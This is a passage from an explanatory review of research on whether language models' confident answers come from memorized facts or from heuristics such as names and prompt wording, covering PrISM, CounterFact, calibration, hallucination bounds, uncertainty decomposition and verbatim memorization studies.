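| Heuristics | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" | 8,352 | 8,414 | 9,224 |
| Exact fact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 | 5,481 | 5,995 |

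Saynova and colleagues sort a model's predictions into four categories. A prediction is generic language modelling if it is the wrong type of answer, for example a word that isn't a place when the question asks for a birthplace. If it is the right type but the model isn't confident, it is guesswork. A confident answer of the right type counts as a heuristic if a superficial cue in the prompt could explain it, and as exact recall if no such cue is found, the answer is correct and the subject is well known. Popularity matters because models are more likely to have memorized facts about well-known subjects, and Saynova and colleagues measured it by Wikipedia page views.

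They looked for three kinds of cue:

- **Overlapping words.** The answer repeats part of the subject, as when GPT-2 XL completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell".
- **Names.** The researchers gave the model a prompt such as "[name] is a common name in the following country:". If the original answer was among the ten most probable next tokens, the name alone could explain it.
- **Prompt wording.** They replaced the subject with "He", "She" or "It". If the original answer was still in the top ten, the model might not have needed the subject at all.

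The sample counts don't show how often each situation occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers wanted clean examples and discarded doubtful cases. They also counted each wording of a fact separately, so the 1,322 exact-recall samples for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts.

### Confident answers about people who don't exist

Saynova and colleagues used invented subjects to find answers that could not come from memory. They generated fantasy names and German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese names, along with names of towns, bands, companies and magazines, and removed any that matched an entry in Wikidata, a large public database. No model can have learned the citizenship of the invented "Hirashima Hideyoshi", yet GPT-2 XL consistently answered "Japan". It also answered "Canada" for "Balo Windhair", probably because "Canada" is a likely word after "has a citizenship of" regardless of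 the subject.

The filters missed some cues. No filter flagged another 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident completions about invented subjects. The model associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and "Adolphe Trudeau" with Quebec. Over half of the 1,771 were about invented capital cities, for which the researchers had no name filter.

Some of the exact-recall samples may therefore also rest on heuristics. For example, a model could link someone named Ong to Singapore because the surname is common there. As an extra safeguard, the researchers required these subjects to be well known, but a subject's popularity doesn't prove that the model used what it had learned about that person.

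### A popular test set, re-examined

Researchers often treat a correct completion as proof of recall. Saynova and colleagues checked this assumption on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Much of the research on where models store facts relies on the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly.

Of these, 510 contained a cue that could explain the answer: 335 in the wording of the prompt, 155 in a person's name and 20 in both. 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorized the fact, including 172 that also contained a cue. Removing both groups and a few items without popularity data leaves about 478 candidates for exact recall, or 40% of the original set. Some of those could be lucky guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording of each fact, so the researchers couldn't test whether the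 model answered consistently across wordings.

They also added random noise to the model's representation of the subject. This should make a recalled answer much less likely, but for 22 items it made the answer *more* likely. One pattern was "[X] is affiliated with the religion of", which the model always completed with "Islam". A few items contained the word "not", so the "correct" completion expressed the opposite of the fact.

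The mixture matters for research on how models work. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject, then restores the model's original internal state at one position and layer at a time. It measures how much of the answer's lost probability returns with each restoration. They found that the middle layers were decisive at the last token of the subject, and took this as a sign that the model retrieves facts there.

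Saynova and colleagues found the same clear peak for exact recall, but not for the other three situations. The late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for generic text and guesswork, while no single position stood out for heuristics. Yet when they combined exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the average showed the peak associated with recall. A researcher who saw only that average would conclude that the model was retrieving facts, although two-thirds of the samples were not recall.

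Another experiment measured how much each answer depended on the subject by blocking the flow of information from the subject to the end of the prompt in GPT-2 XL. The answer's probability fell by up to about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. For heuristics based on the prompt's wording, blocking this flow raised the probability.

### Consistency is not probability

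In PrISM, Saynova and colleagues count an answer as confident if it is among the model's three most probable next tokens for at least five wordings of the same statement, and as a guess if it is in the top three for only one. By this definition, an answer that ranks third with a probability of 0.04 in five wordings is confident, but an answer with a probability of 0.95 in one wording and almost none in the others is not.

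The standard is also stricter for some topics than others. Birthplaces had only five wordings, so an answer had to appear in the top three for all of them. Countries of origin had 16 wordings, many of them nearly identical, such as "was created in" and "created in", and an answer still had to appear in the top three for only five.

PrISM therefore shows that a consistent answer can come from a heuristic, but it doesn't directly show how well the raw probability separates heuristics from recall. The probability seems to carry some extra information, because the causal-tracing results differed between high- and low-probability samples of the same situation. PrISM also suggests that exact-recall answers may generally have higher probabilities, which could explain why they dominated the mixed average.

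### Do the probabilities follow the training data?

Another approach compares a model's probabilities with the contents of its training data. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) call the agreement between them "distributional memorization". A model can score high on this measure without reproducing any passage word for word.

They start by pairing phrases from questions with closely related phrases from the correct answers, using a separate model to judge how close two phrases are in meaning. They then count how often each pair occurs in the same training document:

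P_data(answer phrase | question phrase) = count of both together ÷ count of the question phrase

In an invented example, "Pippi Longstocking" occurs 1,000 times in the training data and "Astrid Lindgren" appears with it 400 times, so P_data is 0.4. The researchers also calculate the probability that the model gives to the answer phrase when it sees the question. Their score is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of log-probabilities:

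score = ρ(log P_data, log P_model), over all phrase pairs in the task

Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the answers, one by the probability the model gives each answer and the other by how often the training data link it to its question. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the correlation was above 0.35 and rose with model size. On the more knowledge-based subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it was above 0.25 but fell with model size. They found no significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K's school maths problems. In translation, larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the training data, which suggests they were combining what they had learned in new ways.

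Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. Large enough models did better on all four tasks when the training data contained more of the relevant phrase pairs, either because they had memorized those pairs or because they had learned a general skill from related text.

The maths result is weak evidence about reasoning, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. The factual correlation is also modest, since 0.35 corresponds to only about 12% of the variation in the rankings. A high count also doesn't rule out guessing from the surname. "Lindgren" and "Sweden" occur together in documents about many Lindgrens, so the answers of a model that guessed this way would also correlate with the counts. The score describes a whole task, so it can't show whether the model has learned a particular fact.

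### Confident mistakes

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) show in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* that a model can give a confident wrong answer by guessing from a person's surname, without having learned the fact. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and trained small models on profiles of half of them. They set a probability ρ that a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise drew the attribute at random.

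Suppose ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 possible birth cities. The probability that a new person was born in the city that matches their surname is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.901. A model that has never seen this person should therefore give that city a probability of about 90%, and its answer will be wrong for about one new person in ten. Its confidence is a sound estimate for people with that surname but reflects no knowledge of the individual.

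As surname patterns grew stronger (higher ρ), methods that try to detect false answers from the model's probabilities or internal states became much less accurate. Models trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people also gave that reply less often, and they recalled fewer facts about the people they had been trained on. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help.

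Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They asked each question ten times. When the names in the question and in the model's usual answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the model gave that answer more consistently and rated its own confidence higher. Wrong answers were also harder to detect in these cases for the two open models on which they tested a full range of detection methods. Shared articles are only a rough sign of a misleading association, because names that appear together may also be linked by a true fact.

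Models can also be confidently wrong about facts they have learned. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then placed a harmless introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, before each question and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. They measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token.

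Between 10% and 40% of these errors had confidence above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. For the base version of the open model Mistral 7B, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the version trained as an assistant, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9, which fits the evidence that post-training can raise confidence without adding knowledge.

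Simhi and colleagues tested two different introductions and found that these confident errors occurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the overlap was 28%, compared with 5% for random selections of errors.

A correct answer to one version of a question might have been luck. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, checked this by adjusting models' internal activity in a way that should help only if the model has already stored the correct answer. The adjustment fixed up to 22% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, and under 8% of the errors on questions it had consistently failed. The difference supports their method of identifying what a model has learned, though most errors remained in both groups.

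### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't give

A low probability for the right answer is also poor evidence that the model hasn't learned the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes storing a fact from being able to recall it, using the example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

They say that a model *encodes* a fact if, given the original Wikipedia text that leads up to the missing detail, it can either supply the detail or answer a question placed after the text. A model *knows* the fact only if it can answer four separate questions without the text: two wordings of a direct question, such as where Oasis first played, and two of the reverse, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk. In each case, more than half of the gradable answers from eight attempts must be correct.

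Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of them, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning reduced this to 11% or 12%. None of the questions needed several steps of logic, so the researchers think reasoning mainly helped the models retrieve facts they had already encoded.

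Rare facts were much harder for Gemini 3 Pro to recall than to encode. It encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% from the most-viewed. A model may therefore complete a sentence from an obscure article with high confidence and still fail to answer a plain question about its content.

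Rewording the question made no significant difference to overall performance in any of 104 comparisons, but reversing it lowered performance. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when the question was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could select correct answers they had failed to produce. Mild rewording may therefore be too easy a test for strong models.

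An average can still hide changes in individual answers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) varied only the instructions and layout around each question. For each of eight open models, they found 18 to 45 pairs of prompts in which one layout produced the correct answer and the other failed.

In extreme cases, a model almost never produces a correct answer that can be identified from its internal states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scored higher. This share was 40% higher, on average, when the scores came from a small classifier trained on the models' internal states than when they came from the best method based on token probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the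 classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

### What rewording and changing the subject add

Each test rules out one explanation for a confident answer. The table shows four of these tests applied to the statement that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden.

| Test | Explanation it can exclude | What could still produce the right answer |
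|---|---|---|
| Ask in several different wordings | Memory of one sentence | A name or prompt heuristic |
| Replace the name with "She" | The wording of the prompt | A Swedish-sounding name |
| Use invented Swedish-sounding names | The sound of the name | A stored sentence about Lindgren |
| Ask about people whose names point to the wrong country | A general reliance on names | Stored sentences about those people |

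The results of a rewording test depend on how many answers must be correct. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tried 30 rewordings of questions that models had got wrong. They treated the knowledge as accessible if the model answered correctly even once, and found that about ten rewordings gave fairly stable results. They also checked that the new wordings did not hint at the answer.

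But on a typical question that passed this test, a Gemma model answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly, and a Llama model only 13%. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly each time would get at least one of 30 independent guesses right 96% of the time. Requiring a correct answer every time, as Calderon and colleagues do across their four questions, makes lucky guesses much less likely, but it also excludes facts that the model can recall only in some contexts.

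Invented subjects provide a baseline for the model's probability. Suppose a model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.90 after "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A researcher repeats the prompt with 99 invented Swedish-sounding names, and the model gives "Sweden" a probability of at least 0.90 for 20 of them. By the formula for matched controls, the p-value is (1 + 20) ÷ 100, or 0.21, so the high probability is little evidence that the model has learned anything about Lindgren. The model may still have learned the fact, but the test could miss this because the name heuristic already makes the probability so high that learning the fact could raise it only slightly.

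A more specific question is harder to answer from the name alone. Lindgren came from Vimmerby, a small town that a model is unlikely to guess just because a name sounds Swedish. If the model gives "Vimmerby" a probability of 0.30 for her and less than 0.01 for each of the 99 invented names, the p-value is 0.01. The 0.30 for "Vimmerby" is then better evidence that the model knows about Lindgren than the 0.90 for "Sweden".

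Real exceptions are useful for the same reason. Scarlett Johansson has a Swedish-sounding surname but was born in New York, so a model that relied on her surname would get her birthplace wrong. If a model answers correctly, the researcher still needs to reword the question, because the model could have memorized a sentence from her biography.

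## What does calibration reveal about where confidence comes from?

Calibration reveals how often a model's confident answers are right, but not whether the model recalled those answers or inferred them. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions come true, so that 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. (Calibrating a memorization test against unseen controls is a different procedure, which sets the test's false-positive rate.)

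### Eighty right answers in a hundred

Suppose four models each answer 100 questions about where people were born, and give every answer a probability of 0.8. An answer is recalled if the model learned it from text about that person, and inferred if the model worked it out from something else, such as the person's name.

| Model | Recalled answers | Right | Inferred answers | Right | Right in total |
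|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 57 | 40 | 23 | 80 |

All four models are perfectly calibrated. Model A recalled every answer, and a fifth of them were wrong. Model B has learned nothing about these people. Model D got 95% of its recalled answers and 57.5% of its inferred answers right, so its confidence is too low for the first group and too high for the second, but the two errors cancel out.

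The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The ECE is 0 for all four models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is also the same for every model: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

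These scores can't separate the models because they need only two inputs for each prediction, a confidence and a judgement of whether the answer was correct (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). Any score based on those inputs alone will be identical for models A and B. To discover the problem with model D, a researcher would first have to use some other method to sort its answers into recalled and inferred. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat the evidence behind an answer as a separate question, to be studied by tracing which training examples influenced the answer.

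### Why base models are usually well calibrated

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave multiple-choice questions to Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each option had a letter, so each answer was a single token. The largest base models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Calibration also depended on the format, and got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

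Free-form answers are harder to score, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the confidence was 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered straight away were nearly always well calibrated, and the less accurate ones were no worse calibrated than the others. A small model can therefore be well calibrated even if it gets most trivia questions wrong.

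Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering its confidence on all of them would reduce the loss, so training should make that change if it is easy to learn. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They assume that pretraining finds the easy adjustments, and support this assumption with partial proofs and their experiments.

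This explanation doesn't depend on how the model gets its answers. If the model is right 60% of the time, the same correction reduces the loss whether it recalls its answers from half-learned biographies or infers them from surnames.

The explanation requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is difficult if it has to work through a problem first. When base models wrote out their reasoning on school maths problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 sampled answers disagreed with it.

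### What post-training changes

Post-training can worsen calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but less so after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the calibration plots.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. Changing the temperature doesn't alter the model's parameters, so it can't affect what the model has stored. Calibration can therefore go from poor to good without any change in what the model knows.

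More recent measurements mostly agree that post-training raises confidence too far. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on the MMLU exam. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22. ECE ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 in the base models and from 0.11 to 0.42 in the post-trained models, which were used in their normal chat format. Removing the chat format eliminated only a small part of the increase.

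They also showed the post-trained models a question with an answer and asked whether the answer was right. On average, the models gave "true" a probability 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, even though their stored knowledge was the same in both cases.

Calibration seems to depend on the kind of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to predict example replies were both fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on people's preferences between replies was not. This fits their explanation, since only the first two kinds of training minimize the loss that rewards accurate probabilities. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's base model was already well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat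 version was more sensitive to the wording.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE than their base versions, at every size and with all three of its confidence measures. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for two Qwen3 models. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, but given how much the format matters, differences in prompts and in how the researchers extracted confidence could be enough to explain it.

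Researchers can even use one model to correct another's confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a 12-billion-parameter base model from Google to adjust the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o, reducing its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. Google's model has its own parameters and training data, so the improvement is not evidence of what GPT-4o has learned.

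Published calibration figures for leading models are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Why a calibrated base model must make mistakes

A well-calibrated model can still make things up, and for some facts it must. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala first made this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and developed it with two colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

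The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which, unlike systematic facts such as sums, can't be worked out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published, 1977. Birthdays are also arbitrary, so a model that has read nothing about a person's birthday can only guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

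The singleton rate is the share of statements that are the only one about their subject. If the training data contained 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them were about someone whose birthday appears only once, the singleton rate would be 20%.

This rate also estimates how much is missing from the data. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that no other statement gives that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source should resemble the removed one, so there is also about a 20% chance that it concerns a person who isn't in the data. This is the Good–Turing estimate of missing mass, the total probability of everything a sample doesn't include. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

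About 20% of birthday questions will therefore concern people the model has never read about. To match the training text, a calibrated base model must state a date about as often as that text does, instead of writing "I don't know". Nearly all the dates it gives for unseen people will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

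E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ is the model's miscalibration. With 100 million examples and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. A calibrated algorithm can provably keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, so the lower limit is close to the best such a model can achieve.

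δ is a much weaker measure than ECE, because it checks only one level of probability. It compares how often the model's own responses have a probability above 1/E with how often the training responses do. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is also the slope of the training loss when all the probabilities above that level are scaled up or down together. If the slope isn't zero, a simple change would reduce the loss, so pretraining should bring δ close to zero.

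The unavoidable errors are about people missing from the data, not necessarily those who appear once. In principle, a model could learn all 20 million singletons perfectly and still face the same limit. Real models probably also get many singletons wrong, since training on a document once usually changes a model's probabilities very little.

A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. It could answer "I don't know" to everything, or only recite its training data. Miao and Kearns tested a less extreme version in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They made a model miscalibrated by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, and it produced fewer false statements. Post-training could similarly teach a model to decline questions, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same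 as a wrong answer.

### When high confidence does imply learning

A calibrated model with no information about a person should spread its probability for their birthday over the whole year and give no date much more than 1/365, so its errors should come with low confidence. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, which suggests that no single date had a probability near 1.

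Suppose a model predicts 1,000 people's birthdays, assigning each prediction a probability of 0.9, and about 900 are right. No general rule could predict birthdays that accurately, so the model must have had information about most of those people, either from its training data or from the prompt.

But this conclusion relies on knowing that birthdays are arbitrary, which the probabilities don't show. A model could produce identical figures for countries of birth from names alone, as model B does. Even for birthdays, the model might have stored only the wording of one sentence. The conclusion also applies only to the answers as a group, since about 100 of them are wrong despite having the same confidence as the rest.

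### The assumptions behind the argument

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, write that Kalai and Vempala's original proof assumes that the model produces statements without a prompt and that every statement in its training data is true. The proof also assumes that true statements are a tiny share of all possible statements and that, given the training data, every statement the model hasn't seen is equally likely to be true. The later version with prompts similarly assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is chosen at random and independently of the other answers and can be written in only one way.

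Das and Srivastava simplify the argument using what they call innovation, the probability that the model produces a statement that isn't in its training data. If the model is calibrated and the training data leave out a lot, innovation must be above zero. Innovation then leads to false statements with high probability, because few of the possible new statements are true. Conversely, if all the training statements are true, any false statement must be new.

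Under the assumptions above, Kalai and Vempala's limit weakened as the training data grew and disappeared once there was enough, unless they also assumed that every unseen statement has the same expected probability in the source. Das and Srivastava obtain limits that don't weaken with more data, without that extra assumption. They also show that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent false statements, because a miscalibrated model that still produces new statements will very probably produce false ones.

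In this framework, a model that never errs only repeats its training data. The framework describes general competence poorly because it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out learning any rule that would favour the true ones. A real model can correctly add two large numbers that never appeared together in its training data, or correctly rephrase a fact in a new sentence. The result is therefore most useful for facts like birthdays. Measuring innovation also requires comparing a model's output with its training data, so the model's confidence alone is not enough.

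### Uncertainty that knowledge would remove

Low confidence can have different sources too. Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so a better-informed model would have less of it. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty is inherent in the text. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a Swedish lake. Anyone who knows the geography can be nearly sure of the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in". But a writer could continue "Vänern is" in many ways, and knowing more about lakes would not help predict which one. A small model might be equally uncertain in both cases.

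Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model's predictions as a stand-in. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on Wikipedia articles written after its training and picked out tokens where its entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, equivalent to choosing among four to eight equally likely options. They then ran the 30-billion-parameter version on the same text. They labelled the small model's uncertainty reducible if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and irreducible if the large model was about as uncertain as the small one.

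Next, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict these labels from the small model's internal activity alone. Its AUC was 0.94, and 0.93 when a 65-billion-parameter model supplied the labels. A threshold on the small model's own entropy had an AUC of only 0.54 in both cases. Part of that gap exists because the researchers had chosen tokens with nearly the same entropy. Across all tokens, the two models' entropies were strongly correlated. Still, the experiment shows that a small model's internal activity can contain information about the source of its uncertainty that its entropy doesn't.

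Probes trained on Wikipedia with the LLaMA models also worked on other kinds of text, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, European Parliament proceedings and questions from Stack Exchange. A probe for a smaller Pythia model scored 0.87 on Wikipedia but only 0.67 on code. The task was easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had left out tokens on which the large model's entropy fell between the two categories. When they included these tokens, accuracy for the 7- and 65-billion-parameter pair fell from about 85% to about 75%.

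Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels. They showed a model a prompt, one of its own guesses, and then the prompt again. They expected a model that lacked knowledge to adopt the guess more readily than one for which many words would fit. The method gave AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but performed close to chance for Pythia.

Later work estimates the two kinds of uncertainty without a larger model. Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, created many slightly different versions of a model by randomly switching off parts of the network. They then split the uncertainty like this:

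entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each version + disagreement between versions

The first term on the right estimates irreducible uncertainty and the second estimates reducible uncertainty. For example, if two versions each give "Sweden" and "Norway" a probability of 0.5, all of the uncertainty (1 bit) is irreducible. If one version gives "Sweden" a probability of 1 and the other gives "Norway" a probability of 1, the average prediction is the same, but all of the uncertainty is reducible. In small open models, the estimate of reducible uncertainty was more closely related to the loss on the actual next token, and the estimate of irreducible uncertainty was more closely related to the entropy.

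Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, note that this way of splitting entropy has been criticized and estimate reducible uncertainty from variance instead. They tracked several such measures through models' written reasoning and used them to predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUC of up to 0.807. Like calibration, this concerns whether an answer is correct, not whether the model recalled or inferred it.

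None of these methods explains high confidence. In the formula above, neither term on the right can be negative, so if the total is close to zero, both terms must be too. A model has hardly any uncertainty to split whether it gives "regret" a probability of 0.99 because it has memorized a village newsletter's motto or gives "rain" the same probability after a mention of an umbrella.

Ahdritz and colleagues used the larger model's high confidence as a label, regardless of its cause. They therefore had to choose text that this model had not memorized. On memorized text, it could have been confident about words that general knowledge would not predict. The labels would then have mixed memorized wording with knowable facts, because the larger model's entropy would have been close to zero for both.

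## Do the model's internals separate recall from prediction?

A model's internal activity contains some information about recall that its output probabilities don't. It is unclear whether this information can distinguish a memorized word from a predictable one when the model is equally confident in both, because researchers have mostly compared memorized text with text the model predicts badly.

Deciding which words count as memorized is also hard. A model can recite a passage without having stored every word, because it could have predicted many of them anyway.

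### Inside one memorized passage

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, estimated how many words of a passage a model could have predicted without training on it. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on almost the same data. The treatment model's data included passages from web pages newer than Pythia's training data, each repeated at regular intervals. The control model's data left those passages out.

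They then examined 2,000 tokens from 120 passages that a 160-million-parameter treatment model had memorized. The control model predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly. The share is probably higher for ordinary prose, because some of the passages had their tokens in random order, which makes them very hard to predict. It should also be higher for larger models. In Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia tests, OLMo 2 32B predicted the next token correctly for 58% of unseen passages.

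If those two figures are a fair range, the model would have correctly predicted roughly 12 to 29 tokens of a memorized 50-token passage without ever seeing the passage. High confidence in those tokens is therefore not evidence of memorization.

Huang and colleagues also tested which tokens depend on the prefix. While the treatment model was reciting a passage, they replaced its internal state at one prefix token, in one layer, with the state from a random piece of text. The share of tokens that depended on the prefix fell as the passage went on. If the model retrieved the whole passage from the prefix, the replacement should be able to disrupt every later token. Many of the tokens that did not depend on the prefix followed from nearby grammar, such as a closing bracket that depended on the opening one or an object that depended on its verb. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model may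 store information about only some of the tokens and fill in the rest with its general knowledge of language.

A model may still predict a token after this damage because it memorized the passage, even if other competent models would not predict that token. By the middle of a passage, the context also contains the memorized words that the model has already written, and those may be enough for it to recall the next one. In the village newsletter's motto, the model could recall "regret" from "eleven brass keys and one" even if its representation of "heron" were damaged. The control model's 25% is therefore a better guide to predictability.

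Another experiment copied internal states from the treatment model into the control model as the control model read the same prefix. Copying the states at one layer could make the control model write the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. When this worked for the next token, it usually still worked if the control model computed that layer with its own parameters. Recall therefore relies heavily on computations that the model would have learned from other text. A few lower layers were exceptions, and probably hold more of the stored information.

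The same mixture may explain why models sometimes seem to memorize a passage after seeing it only once. Huang and colleagues looked at rare training passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could recite. About 54% followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, 21% were slight variants of other text, 17% were counting or repetition, and 8% combined common phrases according to a rule in the prompt. The model could write some of these passages before seeing them in training.

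### Where recited text begins

Confidence might show where recitation starts, even if it can't identify the stored tokens within a passage. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked for this starting point in Pythia models. They prompted the models with 32-token prefixes from the training data and generated 16 more tokens by greedy decoding. They averaged the entropy at each position over 10,000 passages of each kind.

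Entropy fell when the model began a continuation that matched the training text, and rose when it began one that did not. When about half of the continuation matched, entropy fell at the start and rose again near the middle, where the output stopped matching the training text.

The way Chen and colleagues sorted the passages could produce much of this pattern. They called a continuation unmemorized if none of its tokens matched, so the first token in that group was always wrong, and models tend to be uncertain where they make mistakes. The memorized group contained only text that the model got right throughout, for whatever reason. In the unmemorized group, the first token after the prefix was also much rarer, on average, than the last token of the prefix, while in the memorized group it was slightly more common. Unseen text sorted in the same way would probably show similar rises and falls,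 but they tested only training text.

They also trained a classifier to predict which tokens would match, using the model's internal states along with entropy and token frequency. It was right for about 80% of tokens, on data where about half the tokens matched. But it labelled all 16 tokens correctly in only about one in ten continuations.

### Sorting memorized passages by cause

Other researchers sort whole passages by the likely reason the model can reproduce them. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* considers passages for which a Pythia model, given the first 32 tokens, writes the next 32 exactly. It divides them into three categories:

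- **Recitation.** The training data contain at least six copies of the passage, as with many software licences.
- **Reconstruction.** The passage has fewer copies but repeats itself or counts upwards, like "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
- **Recollection.** Neither rule applies, so the model seems to have memorized the passage after seeing it only a few times.

The researchers chose six copies as the dividing line because perplexity at that count differed most between passages the model could reproduce and those it couldn't. For passages with many more copies, the difference almost disappeared, so the model's confidence was little help in predicting which ones it would recite.

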